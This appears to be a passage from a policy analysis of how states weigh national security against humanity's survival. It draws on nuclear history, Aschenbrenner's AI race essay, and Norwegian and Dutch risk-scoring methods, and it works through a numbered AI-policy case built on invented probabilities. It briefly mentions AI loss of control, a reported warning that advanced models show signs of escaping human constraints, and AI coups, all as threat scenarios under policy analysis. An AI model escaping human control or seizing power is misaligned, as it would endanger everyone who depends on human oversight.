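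The limit carries a danger that hardly matters under the other units. If the limit became permanent and humanity needed superhuman AI to reach technological maturity, the result would be permanent stagnation. Suppose there is a 10% chance that nobody will ever be able to lift the limit, and that humanity would then lose 30% of the future's value. The programme avoids this expected loss of 3 points, so with both shares at a half its figure rises from 5 to 8, against 6.5 for the limit. The treaty could reduce the danger by stating what evidence of safety would allow the signatories to raise the limit, and by requiring them to review that evidence at fixed intervals. An automatic expiry date would reduce it further, but governments might then prepare to race as soon as the limit expired.

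## When protecting the state endangers humanity

An official protecting the state's independence chose the fast national programme, while an analyst protecting the species chose the limit, although both used the same invented probabilities. Governments faced a similar choice in 1946, when only one country had the atomic bomb and its leaders had to decide whether to put it under international control. Their decisions are the best historical evidence on whether states that protect themselves also protect everyone else.

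Securitization scholars mostly study what *Macrosecuritization and security constellations* (Buzan and Wæver, 2009) calls the middle level of world politics, where states and groups of similar size treat one another as friends or enemies. A nation has neighbours to compare itself with, and a common enemy strengthens its members' sense of belonging together, whereas humanity has no neighbours. Macrosecuritization happens above this level, when people accept that something threatens a unit larger than a state. It can absorb many smaller conflicts. During the Cold War, for example, a government fighting a local rebellion could describe it as one front in the defence of the free world, or of socialism, and ask for weapons on that basis.

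The larger unit in that example is still one camp, and its enemy is the other camp. Someone who wants to protect humanity from nuclear war has to persuade each camp that the weapons endanger it more than the other camp does.

### Sears's explanation

*Existential Security* (Sears, 2020) compares three ways of thinking about security. National security protects the state, mainly from other states and usually through armed forces, alliances and deterrence. Human security protects individuals. Sears proposed a third frame, existential security, which protects humankind from dangers that people themselves create and that could cause anything from the collapse of civilisation to extinction. Sears wanted states and global institutions to meet these dangers with mutual restraint and resilience, and to plan over generations.

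The longer time frame can reverse the judgement of a policy. A defence minister may be satisfied with a policy that keeps the country safe for the next twenty years, but it fails by Sears's standard if it will probably end in disaster within two hundred.

Sears also argued that treating these dangers as matters of national security could make them worse. A bigger arsenal may protect a country from a hostile army, but it adds to the danger of a war that destroys both sides.

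In his doctoral thesis, Sears asked why states keep putting their own security ahead of humanity's. *Nathan Sears* (Belfield, 2023), a tribute published after his death, lists some of the cases. The great powers agreed to take extraordinary action over the spread of nuclear weapons, biological weapons and nuclear winter, but not over international control of atomic energy, climate change, a ban on nuclear weapons, AI or the loss of biodiversity.

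According to Sears, the outcome depends on the great powers because no world authority can act for humanity. He counts three, the United States, Russia and China, because only they have the means to destroy everyone. Their leaders hear two arguments about the same danger, one for joint restraint to protect humanity and the other for staying ahead to protect the nation. Which argument prevails depends on how stable the balance of power is, who has influence at home, and what leaders believe about the threat. Efforts to protect humanity fail when leaders fear a rival more than the shared danger.

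This explanation fits the cases, but it doesn't prove that the national account causes the failure. Hostility between great powers would produce both patriotic language and failed negotiations, even if the language had no effect on the negotiations. The definition is also partly circular. Sears counts an appeal on humanity's behalf as a failure if states don't reduce the danger enough, so the claim that such failures are dangerous adds nothing to the definition.

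Belfield questions how Sears sorted the cases. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then ran the largest biological weapons programme in history. The treaty had no inspectors, so agreement on the danger was not enough to protect anyone from a country that cheated. Belfield also suggests limits on missile defences as an example of great-power cooperation. The two superpowers agreed to these limits by treaty in 1972, largely because each worried that the other's defences would weaken its own deterrent. Each was protecting itself, but the treaty probably made everyone else safer too.

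In *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024) find, based on nuclear weapons and climate change, that policymakers in a world of states tend to "eternalize" global threats. The term suggests treating threats as permanent conditions instead of emergencies. If so, a danger can go unaddressed even when no one argues that the nation should come first.

### The 1946 proposals

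In January 1946, the American secretary of state, James Byrnes, appointed a committee on atomic control. Acheson (1946), who chaired it, quotes its instructions to study the safeguards "necessary to protect this Government". The committee's advisers, including the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, produced a plan that would have protected other governments as well. They thought inspectors alone could not stop a government determined to cheat, because much of the work needed for a power station is also needed for a bomb. So they proposed an international authority that would control uranium mines and run the dangerous plants, which would be spread over several countries. A government that wanted a bomb would have to seize a plant openly. Other countries would then have time to respond, and would have plants on their own territory.

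President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations. Baruch appealed to humanity, telling the delegates they had to choose "between the quick and the dead". According to OSTI, the American energy department's scientific information office, the original report had avoided the subject of enforcement so as not to suggest mistrust of the Soviet Union. But Baruch wanted violations to bring "immediate and certain" punishment that no member of the Security Council could veto. The United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were working.

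Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, with a ban on atomic weapons first and the details of control later. *The Ambassador in the Soviet Union (Smith) to the Secretary of State*, a telegram from the American ambassador in Moscow, quotes his proposal that the agreement also "provide for destruction of existing stores".

If everyone complied, the world would end up with no bombs and working controls whether controls or disarmament came first, but the order determined which country would be exposed on the way. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would open its mines and factories to foreigners while the Americans still had the bomb, and a majority friendly to Washington could vote to punish it. Under Gromyko's plan, the Americans would destroy their bombs and trust a closed country not to build any. Stalin had ordered a crash programme in 1945, which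 produced a successful test in 1949.

On December 30, 1946, the UN's atomic commission adopted the American principles by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, according to Peter Kihss's dispatch in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*. Gromyko repeated his objection to losing the veto. The vote achieved little because the plan could not work without the Soviet Union.

The failure supports Sears only in part. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), a study of the years 1944 to 1951, found that radical schemes for international control can win broad support, but that this support can be tenuous and cynical. Truman was only half persuaded by such schemes, and Stalin seems never to have considered one seriously, so more talk of humanity in Washington would probably not have changed his mind. A smaller bargain may have been possible, however.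 In the IAEA Bulletin (1986), a former scientific adviser to the French delegation recalled that a 1947 Soviet proposal closely resembled the later Non-Proliferation Treaty.

The dispute over the order of steps applies to the running case. A government may want the limit but refuse to sign because it would have to stop work before it could check that its rival had stopped. Negotiators can reduce this problem by dividing the agreement into small stages, each with its own inspections, so that neither side loses much if the other cheats in any stage.

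### Why each generation keeps the bomb

*Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026), an article in the European Journal of International Relations, examines how a technology that could destroy humanity gets adopted and then becomes so hard to remove. Part of the explanation is the Collingridge dilemma. A technology is easiest to control when it is new, but at that stage people disagree about how dangerous it is. By the time they agree, they depend on it. In 1946 the United States had a few atomic bombs and no long-term plan for them. Twenty years later, alliances, armed services, laboratories and thousands of careers depended on nuclear weapons.

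Nuclear weapons seem to make major wars rarer but the worst possible war far more destructive. A hypothetical example, which leaves out any conventional wars that deterrence fails to prevent, shows why a country might accept this trade-off even if it is bad for the world.

| | Major war in a world without nuclear weapons | Nuclear war in a world that relies on deterrence |
|---|---|---|
| Chance per year | 2% | 0.1% |
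| Deaths in the country | 5 million | 80 million |
| Deaths worldwide | 60 million | 3 billion |
| Expected deaths per year in the country | 100,000 | 80,000 |
| Expected deaths per year worldwide | 1.2 million | 3 million |

A government that counts only its own citizens keeps its nuclear weapons, because by that count they save 20,000 lives a year on average, while an analyst who counts everybody would get rid of them. The next generation faces the same annual risks, so it keeps the weapons for the same reason. If the chance of a nuclear war is 0.1% a year, it is about 10% within a century and 63% within a thousand years, so the policy probably ends in disaster even though no generation had a selfish reason to abandon it.

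Public pressure does little to change this pattern. Surveys during the Cold War and since have found that many Americans and Russians think nuclear war could well kill them, yet most don't name it among their country's biggest problems. They tend to see it as a problem for the distant future or one they can't do anything about.

Lewis-Jones (2025), in *Addressing Humanity's failure to establish Existential Security*, argues that governments become attached to being nuclear powers, so disarmament threatens their idea of what kind of country they lead. This would help explain why they keep the weapons even when the drawbacks have come to outweigh the benefits. He thinks states will protect humanity only if they come to see its survival as part of their national interest.

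### The case for deterrence

Defenders of nuclear deterrence can reply that it has protected both states and humanity. The great powers fought two world wars in the thirty years before the bomb and have not fought each other on that scale in the 81 years since. If fear of nuclear war is the reason, many millions of people are alive because states pursued their own security.

In the example, the interests of the country and of humanity conflict only when the annual risk of nuclear war is between 0.04% and 0.125%. At lower risks, keeping the weapons saves lives both at home and worldwide, while at higher risks it leads to more deaths even in the country that keeps them.

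Eighty-one years of peace can't show which range the real risk is in. Even at a risk of 3.6% a year, there would have been a 5% chance of avoiding nuclear war for that long. Other things may also have kept the peace, including trade and the norm against conquest. Lewis-Jones cites a series of fifteen war games about a conflict between the United States and China over Taiwan, three of which ended in a large nuclear exchange with hundreds of millions of casualties. The results are some evidence of how such a war might escalate, but not of how likely it is to start.

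The acceptable risk of nuclear war also depends on which loss the analyst wants to prevent. If RAND is right that such a war would leave survivors, an analyst who wants to protect only the species can accept a higher risk than one who wants to protect civilisation.

The logic of lock-in may also apply to AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares compare AI companies to people climbing a ladder in the dark. Each rung brings five times as much money, but the top rung explodes and kills everyone, and nobody knows which rung is the top. A company that expects the next rung to be safe has reason to climb it, and will have the same reason again once it gets there.

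Unlike the danger from the bomb, the danger from AI could pass once people learn to make superhuman systems safe. Bostrom distinguishes between state risks, which build up for as long as people stay in a dangerous situation, and transition risks, which they pass through once. If AI poses a transition risk, a government might reasonably accept some danger to get through it. But safety may need continuous work as systems change, with new chances to fail every year, which would make AI more like the bomb.

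### Aschenbrenner's race

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, published *Situational Awareness*, a long essay that became the best-known case for treating advanced AI as a national security matter. He expected AI systems to take over AI research within a few years and then advance quickly to superintelligence. He argued that whoever had it first would gain a decisive military advantage, perhaps even over countries with nuclear weapons. He concluded that "the United States must win", and expected the government to take charge of the work in a single secret project.

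Aschenbrenner acknowledged that people might lose control of the technology. He thought researchers could solve this problem if they had enough time, and that an American lead would provide it, so on his view protecting the nation is also the way to protect humanity. A lead of a year or two would let the project spend an extra six months on safety during the most dangerous period, but a lead of a month or two would not.

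Critics who drew on Sears's work replied that the essay would help cause the race it described. If American officials believe the country's survival depends on being first, they will fund a crash programme. Chinese officials will see it and start their own, confirming the Americans' fears. The critics also doubted that officials who had a lead would recognise it. In the late 1950s American politicians worried about a "missile gap" when their own country was ahead, and the Manhattan Project carried on after it became clear that Germany had no bomb.

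One can accept the critics' mechanism and still think Aschenbrenner was right about China. If Chinese leaders would race anyway, American silence would not stop them. He also did not invent the rivalry. A 2019 report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the president and Congress, already mentioned China 696 times. But his argument needed a serious comparison between a pause and a race, and he dismissed a pause in a few words as "clearly not the way".

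The weakest step is the assumption that the winner would use its lead for safety. Aschenbrenner thought a lead would allow the country to slow down, but when reporters asked Trump about a slowdown in September 2026, he cited the lead as a reason not to slow down.

### Threats and risks in official language

In *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025) examined how Americans describe the dangers of AI. They chose 25 texts by government bodies, technical and scientific experts, and two news outlets, CNN and The New York Times. They labelled passages with 30 codes, such as "adversary", "militarization" and "regulation", recorded how often each code occurred and which ones appeared together, and then interpreted the passages in context.

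Some government bodies wrote about AI in terms of threats, with an enemy and an urgent need to act, while others wrote about risks that officials could manage with rules and monitoring. In the 2019 commission report, "militarization" made up 10.7% of all coded passages and "regulation" 3.3%. In President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, the figures were 1.6% and 20.3%. The expert texts, except *Situational Awareness*, mostly focused on protecting humanity.

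These counts partly reflect each document's purpose. An order that sets rules will mention regulation, and a report on defence will mention armies, whatever their writers fear most. The sample is also small, and the researchers chose it by hand. They considered whether the difference might depend on which party was in power, with more threat language under Trump and more risk language under Biden, but called the evidence inconclusive. One of Trump's orders, from 2020, leaned towards risk language. Since the study covers only texts, it also can't show that either way of writing led to a particular policy.

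Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells favour the language of risk because they think it allows steadier and more cooperative policy. They point out that many rules don't require emergency language. Aviation and drug companies already report test results to regulators, and AI developers could do the same. But a system in which a government or an international agency registered, monitored and controlled every model above a certain capability would probably require securitization first. The limit in the running case is close to such a system, so its supporters may have to use the emergency language they distrust in their opponents.

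Governments may also mean different things by the same words. Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, examined which terms occur near "safety" in official AI documents from 2023 to 2025. The terms included robustness and reliability in American texts, and health and the internal market in European ones. In Chinese texts, the term most closely associated with *anquan*, which covers both safety and security, was stability. They conclude that the three governments use the same vocabulary to regulate different things.

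This is a useful warning to anyone who reads a joint statement on AI safety as an agreement. It is less of an obstacle to a treaty, because negotiators can agree on something they can count, as Washington and Moscow did when they limited the number of their missiles despite disagreeing about what peace meant.

### Beijing and Washington in 2026

In November 2026, *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* The essay warned that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve themselves, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. "Human survival" is also much harder to misread than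 *anquan*, which can mean either "safety" or "security".

The latest American statements are mostly about protecting the nation. Trump dismissed the critics' warnings in September, and the House chairmen's report in November was about the rivalry with China. Only the Chinese side has recently published a warning about humanity's survival in a journal of that standing.

The Chinese warning about AI may be self-interested, because China is behind and a slowdown would help it catch up. The Soviet Union also had selfish reasons when it proposed banning the atomic bomb in 1946, before it had one, but the bomb was still dangerous. A selfish motive doesn't make the warning false. Still, a government gives up very little by publishing an essay. It would be much better evidence that Chinese leaders put the shared danger first if they let foreign inspectors into a Chinese data centre, or held back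 a model that Chinese companies wanted to sell.

### Telling agreement from conflict

States often make everyone safer for selfish reasons. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells give the example of a government that fears AI-designed pathogens. It might require developers to limit what their models can do in biology, and laboratories to screen orders for dangerous DNA, which would protect people in other countries too. An American rule that made companies guard their model weights against Chinese spies would also keep the weights from terrorists. The United States gave up its biological weapons to keep such weapons from spreading to its adversaries, and the risk of a biological attack fell for everyone.

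A race is different, because a country can't gain a lead without its rival falling behind. Each side has reason to take less care, and the side that is behind may turn to sabotage.

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells conclude that the effects of securitization depend less on what is being protected than on how people describe the threat and what they do about it. That is right for DNA screening, which an analyst would recommend whether she wanted to protect the state or humanity. It is less convincing for a technology race, because a careful rival's lead is still a loss to the state but not necessarily to humanity.

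One way to tell the cases apart is to ask whether the government would want its rival to copy the measure. It should welcome Chinese DNA screening and, on balance, probably better protection for Chinese model weights, although that would make its own spying harder. It would not welcome a Chinese crash programme. A measure that helps the state only while its rival lacks it may well endanger humanity.

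In the running case, the choice between the fast programme and the limit depends heavily on the rival. Suppose the programme makes the rival hurry, so that, compared with the limit, it lowers the chance of coercion by 3 percentage points instead of 10 and raises the chance of loss of control by 7 points instead of 4. The programme is then worse for both the state's independence and the species, so both analysts choose the limit. Alternatively, suppose the rival would cheat on the limit and build superhuman AI carelessly. If the programme would then lower the chance of loss of control by 2 points, both analysts choose the programme. They disagree only if the programme protects the country from its rival but increases the danger to everyone.

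The government can look for evidence on each of these points. It can compare the dates of its announcements with changes in the rival's chip purchases, data centre construction and hiring to check whether the rival is responding to the government's actions. A jump after each announcement would support Aschenbrenner's critics, while steady growth that began earlier would support him. The government can test whether cheating would succeed by having its own engineers try to hide a large training run from inspectors. It also needs to know whether careful developers keep better control of their models than careless ones, which outside evaluators can test by giving models from both countries the same tasks.

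If the programme's leaders expect a lead to buy time for safety, they can provide further evidence before the work begins by stating publicly how large a lead would be enough, what they would stop doing once they had it, and who could make them stop.

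## Comparing several units in one analysis

Governments rarely protect only one thing. After a flood, a minister has to answer for deaths, ruined houses and closed courts, and nobody has agreed how many ruined houses are as bad as one death. Many countries handle this with a national risk assessment, in which they periodically compare the dangers they face by likelihood and by harm to a list of values. Norway and the Netherlands publish their scoring rules in enough detail for anyone to apply them to the running case.

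### Norway's ten scales

Norway's Directorate for Civil Protection (DSB) starts from five "societal assets": life and health, nature and culture, the economy, societal stability, and democratic values together with the capacity to govern. Its method, set out in *Risk Analysis at a Societal Level* (2019), gives each asset two consequence types, such as deaths and serious injuries for life and health. In a seminar, 20 to 40 specialists work through a detailed scenario, such as a storm in the inner Oslo Fjord, and grade the harm of each type. The grades are worth 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 points, and a type that the event doesn't affect gets none. One to five deaths count for 1 point and more than 300 for 16. DSB adds up the points for all ten types, so a scenario can get at most 160, and calls any total above 70 "very large".

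The specialists grade harm to democratic values by rating four things from 0 to 3: the threat to parliament and government, the threat to other institutions such as courts and the media, the attack on values such as equality and free expression, and the attack on people's personal security. The average of the four ratings determines the points.

Suppose the group in the seizure scenario takes power permanently without killing anyone or damaging anything. The loss of democracy gets 16 points. If the public's shock also gets the top grade, the total is 32, which is only "moderate" on DSB's scale. An accident that kills 301 people, seriously injures 1,201 and does more than 10 billion kroner of direct damage gets 48, which is "large".

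The odd result comes from adding the points without choosing weights, which in effect weights all ten types equally. Each type has the same maximum, so harm to democratic values can never contribute more than 16 of the 160 points. Irreparable damage to three protected cultural environments, such as historic town centres, also counts for as much as 301 deaths. DSB warns that its matrix, which plots these totals against likelihood, "cannot simply be used for further analysis and prioritisation".

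Coercion is harder to score. *Analyser av krisescenarioer 2019* (2019), DSB's assessment based on this method, didn't use the tenth consequence type, loss of territorial control, because none of its 25 scenarios involved such a loss. DSB wants to revise the scale before anyone uses it so that it covers, among other things, a foreign power's threats to make Norwegian authorities submit to its demands, which is almost exactly the coercion scenario. Norway had therefore listed sovereignty as something to protect without having a working measure of its loss.

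### The Dutch interests

The Netherlands protects six "national security interests". RIVM, the Dutch public health institute, lists them in English as territorial security, physical safety, economic security, ecological security, social and political stability, and the international legal order. The last was added after the 2012 guide *Working with scenarios, risk assessment and capabilities*, which had only the other five. The list does not include humanity's survival, but some of the interests extend beyond the country. Territorial security includes the independence of EU and NATO allies, and the international legal order includes human rights and working multilateral institutions.

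ANV, a network of research institutes and intelligence services, used these interests to assess more than sixty scenarios in its *Rijksbrede Risicoanalyse Nationale Veiligheid* (2022). The analysis is over four years old, but the Dutch government's *Internationale veiligheidsstrategie 2026-2030* (2026) confirmed in June that it still underlies government-wide security policy. A new edition should be due, because NIPV's *Achtergronddocument bij Handleiding Regionale Risico inventarisatie en analyse* (2026) gives the usual interval as about four years.

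ANV divides the six interests into 18 criteria and grades each from A to E. For deaths and costs, each grade starts at ten times the level of the one before, and the top grade starts at 10,000 deaths or €50 billion. A scenario counts as disrupting society if it does serious harm to any one interest, and "serious" begins at 100 deaths or €500 million.

This rule handles a bloodless seizure of power better than Norway's sum does. ANV's analysts would judge how badly, and for how long, the seizure affected parliament, the civil service, the police, the courts and constitutional rights. If the harm was serious, the scenario would count as disruptive even if nobody died and the economy grew. The rule prevents the total loss of one thing from being hidden in an average, but it doesn't show whether a seizure is worse than a flood.

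The Dutch also have trouble measuring coercion. They define territorial security as the undisturbed functioning of independent states "in the widest sense", which covers a country that takes orders from a rival. But ANV's *Leidraad risicobeoordeling Rijksbrede Risicoanalyse Nationale Veiligheid* (2022) grades the loss of territory by area, duration and population density. Coercion without occupation might therefore get a low grade. The scale also doesn't distinguish well between severe occupations, since losing more than a quarter of the country for a month normally gets an E, the highest grade, and so does losing all of it permanently.

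### Catastrophes beyond the top grade

Any scale with an open top category gives the same score to everything in that category. For example, two events might each have a 9% chance of happening in Norway within a century, one killing 301 people and the other killing all 5.6 million. The expected number of deaths is 27 for the first and about 500,000 for the second, but both get 16 points for deaths and a "very low" likelihood. The other scales don't correct for this. Several of them count survivors who are injured, evacuated or without electricity, so extinction can score lower on those scales than a bad storm.

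A scale with a low ceiling suits accidents. The fire on the ferry *Scandinavian Star* killed 159 people in 1990, and a scale whose second grade began at 10,000 deaths would put it in the same grade as a car crash. But a low ceiling is a problem when an analyst uses the same scale for pandemics or AI. Boyd and Wilson, two New Zealand researchers, reported in 2023 that of nine countries in a recent comparison, only Switzerland and the Netherlands had a top grade roughly as severe as Covid-19. Even their scales would have put Covid-19 in the same grade as something much worse.

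Adding grades would help, but the points also have to grow fast enough. If ANV kept multiplying the number of deaths by ten at each grade, five more grades would extend its scale from 10,000 deaths to the whole human population. If each grade were worth twice as many points as the last, as in Norway, extinction would get 512 points and a disaster that killed 10,000 people would get 16. Extinction would then count as 32 times as bad, although it kills 800,000 times as many people. For losses this large, analysts do better to use the number of deaths instead of points.

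Estimating likelihood is another problem. DSB doesn't do it for deliberate acts, mainly because their likelihood can change faster than that of accidents. That is a reasonable concern, but coercion and seizure are both deliberate, and a government choosing between the programme and the limit needs to know which policy makes each more likely. ANV does rate the likelihood of deliberate acts, partly by how conceivable the scenario is and whether there are concrete signs of it. A new danger gives few signs, so this method tends to rate familiar dangers as more likely.

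DSB also analyses only events whose prerequisites exist today. This suits an agency deciding which pumps and ambulances to buy, but it would exclude superhuman AI until somebody had built it, and the government in the running case has to choose before then. ANV gives more attention to future threats. It describes "slumbering threats", which build up over ten to twenty years and often pass a point after which they are very hard to reverse, and "wild cards", which are conceivable but hard to picture. Gradual disempowerment fits the first description well, and loss of control fits the second. But ANV only describes such threats in words, so neither would appear in the diagram that ranks the other risks.

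DSB gives one likelihood for the exact scenario and another for any event of that type, a practice worth copying. For example, the chance of a quick clay landslide within a century is 4% in one part of Trondheim but 35% across ten such areas. Similarly, someone who finds a particular story about an AI coup far-fetched may still have to accept that the chance of some AI coup is considerable.

### Vlek's evaluation

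Vlek (2013), in *How Solid Is the Dutch (and the British) National Risk Assessment?*, called an earlier version of the Dutch method thoroughly elaborated but doubted that its results were scientifically solid. He criticized its rigid scoring of harm and its lack of a clear rule for deciding which risks to accept. He also objected that analysts mixed different methods of estimating likelihood, were half-hearted about defining risk as probability times effect, and forced very different scenarios into one comparison. He feared that experts might pre-empt decisions that belong to politicians.

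Analysts can estimate the likelihood of a flu epidemic by counting past epidemics, but for a foreign attack they have to judge somebody's intentions. Showing both likelihoods in the same diagram makes them look equally well founded. In the running case, all three probabilities rest on judgment, as the attack's does.

The method's designers had already dealt with part of the charge of rigidity through a "pluralistic weighting approach" and tests of how far the results depend on the assumptions (Pruyt and Wijnmalen, 2010). If a risk ranks high whether the analyst gives more weight to lives or to the economy, the choice of weights matters little. The 2022 analysis also leaves more to politicians. It identifies the most likely scenarios, the most harmful ones and those that are high on both counts, but leaves the choice among these priorities to the government's strategy. A sea flood and a new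 pandemic like Covid-19 rank as the most harmful, while wildfires and flu epidemics are among the most likely. Leaving that choice to the government partly answers Vlek's worry about pre-emption, but ministers still have no rule for deciding how much risk is acceptable.

Boyd and Wilson tested how much such choices matter. They ranked six hypothetical risks by expected deaths, then varied the time horizon, the discount on future losses, the severity of the scenario and the decision rule. The ranking changed in seven of eight analyses. They also showed that two risks can sit close together in the high-priority corner of a risk matrix even when one has twenty times the expected deaths of the other. They want governments to replace the matrix with a list of risks ranked by expected harm, including threats to all of humanity. By their estimates, several of those threats cause more expected deaths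 a year than all the usual natural hazards combined, even counting only people now alive.

A list of expected deaths is only as reliable as its probabilities, which can be very unstable. Boyd and Wilson cite a solar storm whose estimated annual probability was 1 in 80 in the 2015 Swiss assessment and 1 in 1,700 in the 2020 one. The matrix has the same problem but makes it harder to see. It is better to give the numbers and show how far they would have to move to change the decision.

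### What counts as a catastrophe in AI rules

Rules on AI also name several units at once. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) finds that the EU's AI Act, the AI framework from the US standards institute NIST and an international scientific report list similar outcomes in different words. But a comparison with California's SB 53 of 2025 shows that similar lists can protect different things.

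| Rule | What it protects | When a risk counts as extreme |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole | "Systemic risk": significant effects on the EU market that can spread at scale, with no figure |
| California's SB 53 | People and property | "Catastrophic risk": more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from one incident of certain kinds |
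| NIST's AI framework | Individuals, groups, society, organisations and wider systems, including the environment | "Unacceptable" risk: for example, when severe harm is occurring or catastrophic risks are present, with no figure |

A bloodless seizure would not meet SB 53's definition unless it destroyed a great deal of property. It could well count as a systemic risk in the EU, because it would harm fundamental rights and society. But the EU's act doesn't apply to AI systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, so it might not cover a fast national programme. NIST's framework could cover all three scenarios, but it is voluntary and lets each organisation decide how much risk to tolerate. An organisation may well start with the risks to itself.

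SB 53's threshold is even lower than Norway's top grade, but this does less harm because a legal threshold sets the point at which a developer's duties begin, and a rule that covers an event with 50 deaths also covers one that kills eight billion people. The threshold would be a problem if an official used it to rank dangers, because a chemical attack that injured 51 people and the extinction of humanity would both be classed as "catastrophic".

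A threshold that uses both deaths and money also suggests an exchange rate between them. Dividing the money by the deaths gives about 33 million kroner (roughly $3 million) per death in Norway, €5 million in the Netherlands, and $20 million in SB 53 if serious injuries are ignored. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, the top level of severity starts at a million deaths or $100 billion in damage, which is only $100,000 per death. American transport officials value preventing one death at more than $10 million.

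The people who set these thresholds may not have intended any exchange rate, but it affects how to read the results. The experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks at least a 10% chance of reaching the top level within five years. For one risk, an expert may have imagined a million deaths, and for another an expensive series of cyberattacks, or lasting damage to democracy or privacy. An analyst who protects the species can't tell from these answers how worried the experts were about extinction. (The survey also asked about risks to the welfare of AI systems, but none of its ten areas of harm included the systems themselves.)

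### The running case in numbers

To avoid these problems, the government in the running case can calculate the chance of losing each unit separately. The probabilities below are invented and cover the next twenty years. At most one of the three scenarios happens in that time.

| Policy | Coercion | Seizure | Loss of control | None of these |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast national programme | 5% | 4% | 3% | 88% |
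| Verified international limit | 8% | 2% | 1% | 89% |

The state loses its independence under coercion and loss of control. Democratic institutions are lost in all three scenarios if coercion destroys them completely, and the species is lost only when everyone dies. Only the developer faces insolvency, which its computing commitments make more likely under the limit.

| Protected unit | Chance of loss: programme | Chance of loss: limit | Better policy |
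|---|---|---|---|
| Independence of the state | 5 + 3 = 8% | 8 + 1 = 9% | Programme |
| Democratic institutions | 5 + 4 + 3 = 12% | 8 + 2 + 1 = 11% | Limit |
| Human species | 3% | 1% | Limit |
| Developer (insolvency only) | 5% | 25% | Programme |

The first two results are almost ties. Nobody can estimate the chance of a coup to within a percentage point, so an official who protects only independence has little reason to insist on the programme. The other two results are more robust. The programme triples the risk to the species, and the limit makes insolvency five times as likely. The developer therefore has the clearest interest in the programme, which matters when it advises the government on national security.

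If coercion would destroy only half of democratic self-government, the expected loss is 9.5% under the programme and 7% under the limit, which strengthens the case for the limit. For worldwide civilisation, the figures are the same as for the species unless one policy makes a major war more likely. Even if seizure would destroy none of humanity's long-term potential, the programme is better for that potential only if coercion would destroy more than two thirds of the future's value.

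Analyzing the units separately also shows how much danger remains under the better policy. For a country of ten million people, a 1% chance of everyone dying within twenty years means 5,000 expected deaths a year in that country. Sweden, with about the same population, has a little over 200 road deaths a year. A government that chose the limit would still have good reason to spend heavily on reducing the remaining risk.

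The most uncertain number is probably *r*, the chance of coercion under the limit in percentage points, because it depends on whether a rival can cheat. The risk to the state's independence is 8 points under the programme and *r* + 1 under the limit, so the programme is better when *r* is above 7. The risk to democracy is 12 points under the programme and *r* + 3 under the limit, so the programme is better when *r* is above 9. The two analysts therefore both choose the limit when *r* is below 7, both choose the programme when it is above 9, and disagree only in between.

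The table also treats coercion and extinction as equally bad for the state. An official who counts extinction as *w* times as bad as coercion gets

programme: 5 + 3*w*
limit: 8 + *w*

The limit is better when *w* is more than 1.5. Most officials who put the state first would surely say that the death of every citizen is more than 1.5 times as bad as foreign domination. On these numbers they should choose the limit, even though they rank the state above every other good that people must be alive to enjoy. The Cold War slogan "better dead than red" implies a *w* of less than one, but a person who believes it is also choosing death for everyone who disagrees, including people in other countries.

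The required weight depends on the danger from the rival. With *r* left open, the limit is better when

*w* > (*r* − 5) / 2

If cheating raised the chance of coercion to 25%, an official would have to consider extinction more than ten times as bad as coercion to choose the limit. Officials would disagree about whether it is, but they would be arguing about a stated number.

### Disputes about facts and disputes about units

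Suppose a defence minister chooses to protect the nation's independence and estimates *r* at 12%, while a member of parliament chooses to protect democracy and estimates it at 5%. The minister therefore wants the programme, while the member of parliament wants the limit. They may accuse each other of neglecting democracy or the nation. A scientist who chooses to protect the species then joins the discussion.

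| Protected unit | If *r* is 12% | If *r* is 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Independence of the state | Programme (8 against 13) | Limit (8 against 6) |
| Democratic institutions | Programme (12 against 15) | Limit (12 against 8) |
| Human species | Limit (3 against 1) | Limit (3 against 1) |

The minister and the member of parliament would each change sides if they accepted the other's estimate. So their dispute is about facts, despite the accusations, and a good test of the inspections could settle it. If both put *r* at 8%, the dispute would be about units, and further evidence about cheating would help only if it moved the estimate outside the range of 7% to 9%.

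The minister and the scientist disagree partly about probabilities and partly about what to protect. The minister would choose the limit too if he accepted the scientist's figure of 5%. But accepting his 12% wouldn't change her choice, because she is counting deaths and coercion doesn't kill anyone. An analysis should therefore check whether each side would change its choice if it used the other's probabilities.

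The scientist would switch to the programme if a cheating rival were careless enough to raise the chance of loss of control under the limit to more than 3%. People who test the inspections should therefore ask how careful a cheater would be, as well as whether it would get caught.

The same table shows which alliances may not last. The scientist and the member of parliament both support the limit at 5%, but she would leave if the inspectors turned out to be easily fooled. The minister and the developer both support the programme at 12%. If the inspectors proved reliable, the minister would leave, but the developer would stay because its insolvency does not depend on *r*.

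People can also adjust their probabilities to suit the policy they want. A minister who dislikes foreign inspectors may find it easy to believe that they will fail. The government can reduce this bias by collecting estimates from forecasters before anyone calculates which policy the estimates support, and by asking for the weights separately. It should publish the estimates and the weights, along with the values of *r* and *w* at which the decision changes.

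### Six policies tested against each unit

Analysts seldom have probabilities for real policies, but they can still judge whether each policy makes the loss of a unit more or less likely. The table at the end lists these judgements for six policies. Some of the entries need explaining.

The American Super Intelligence Force resembles the fast programme, so its effect on the state again depends on how rivals respond. The United States has limited sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, though the rules have changed several times. These limits may preserve an American lead, but that helps the species only if the United States uses the extra time for safety.

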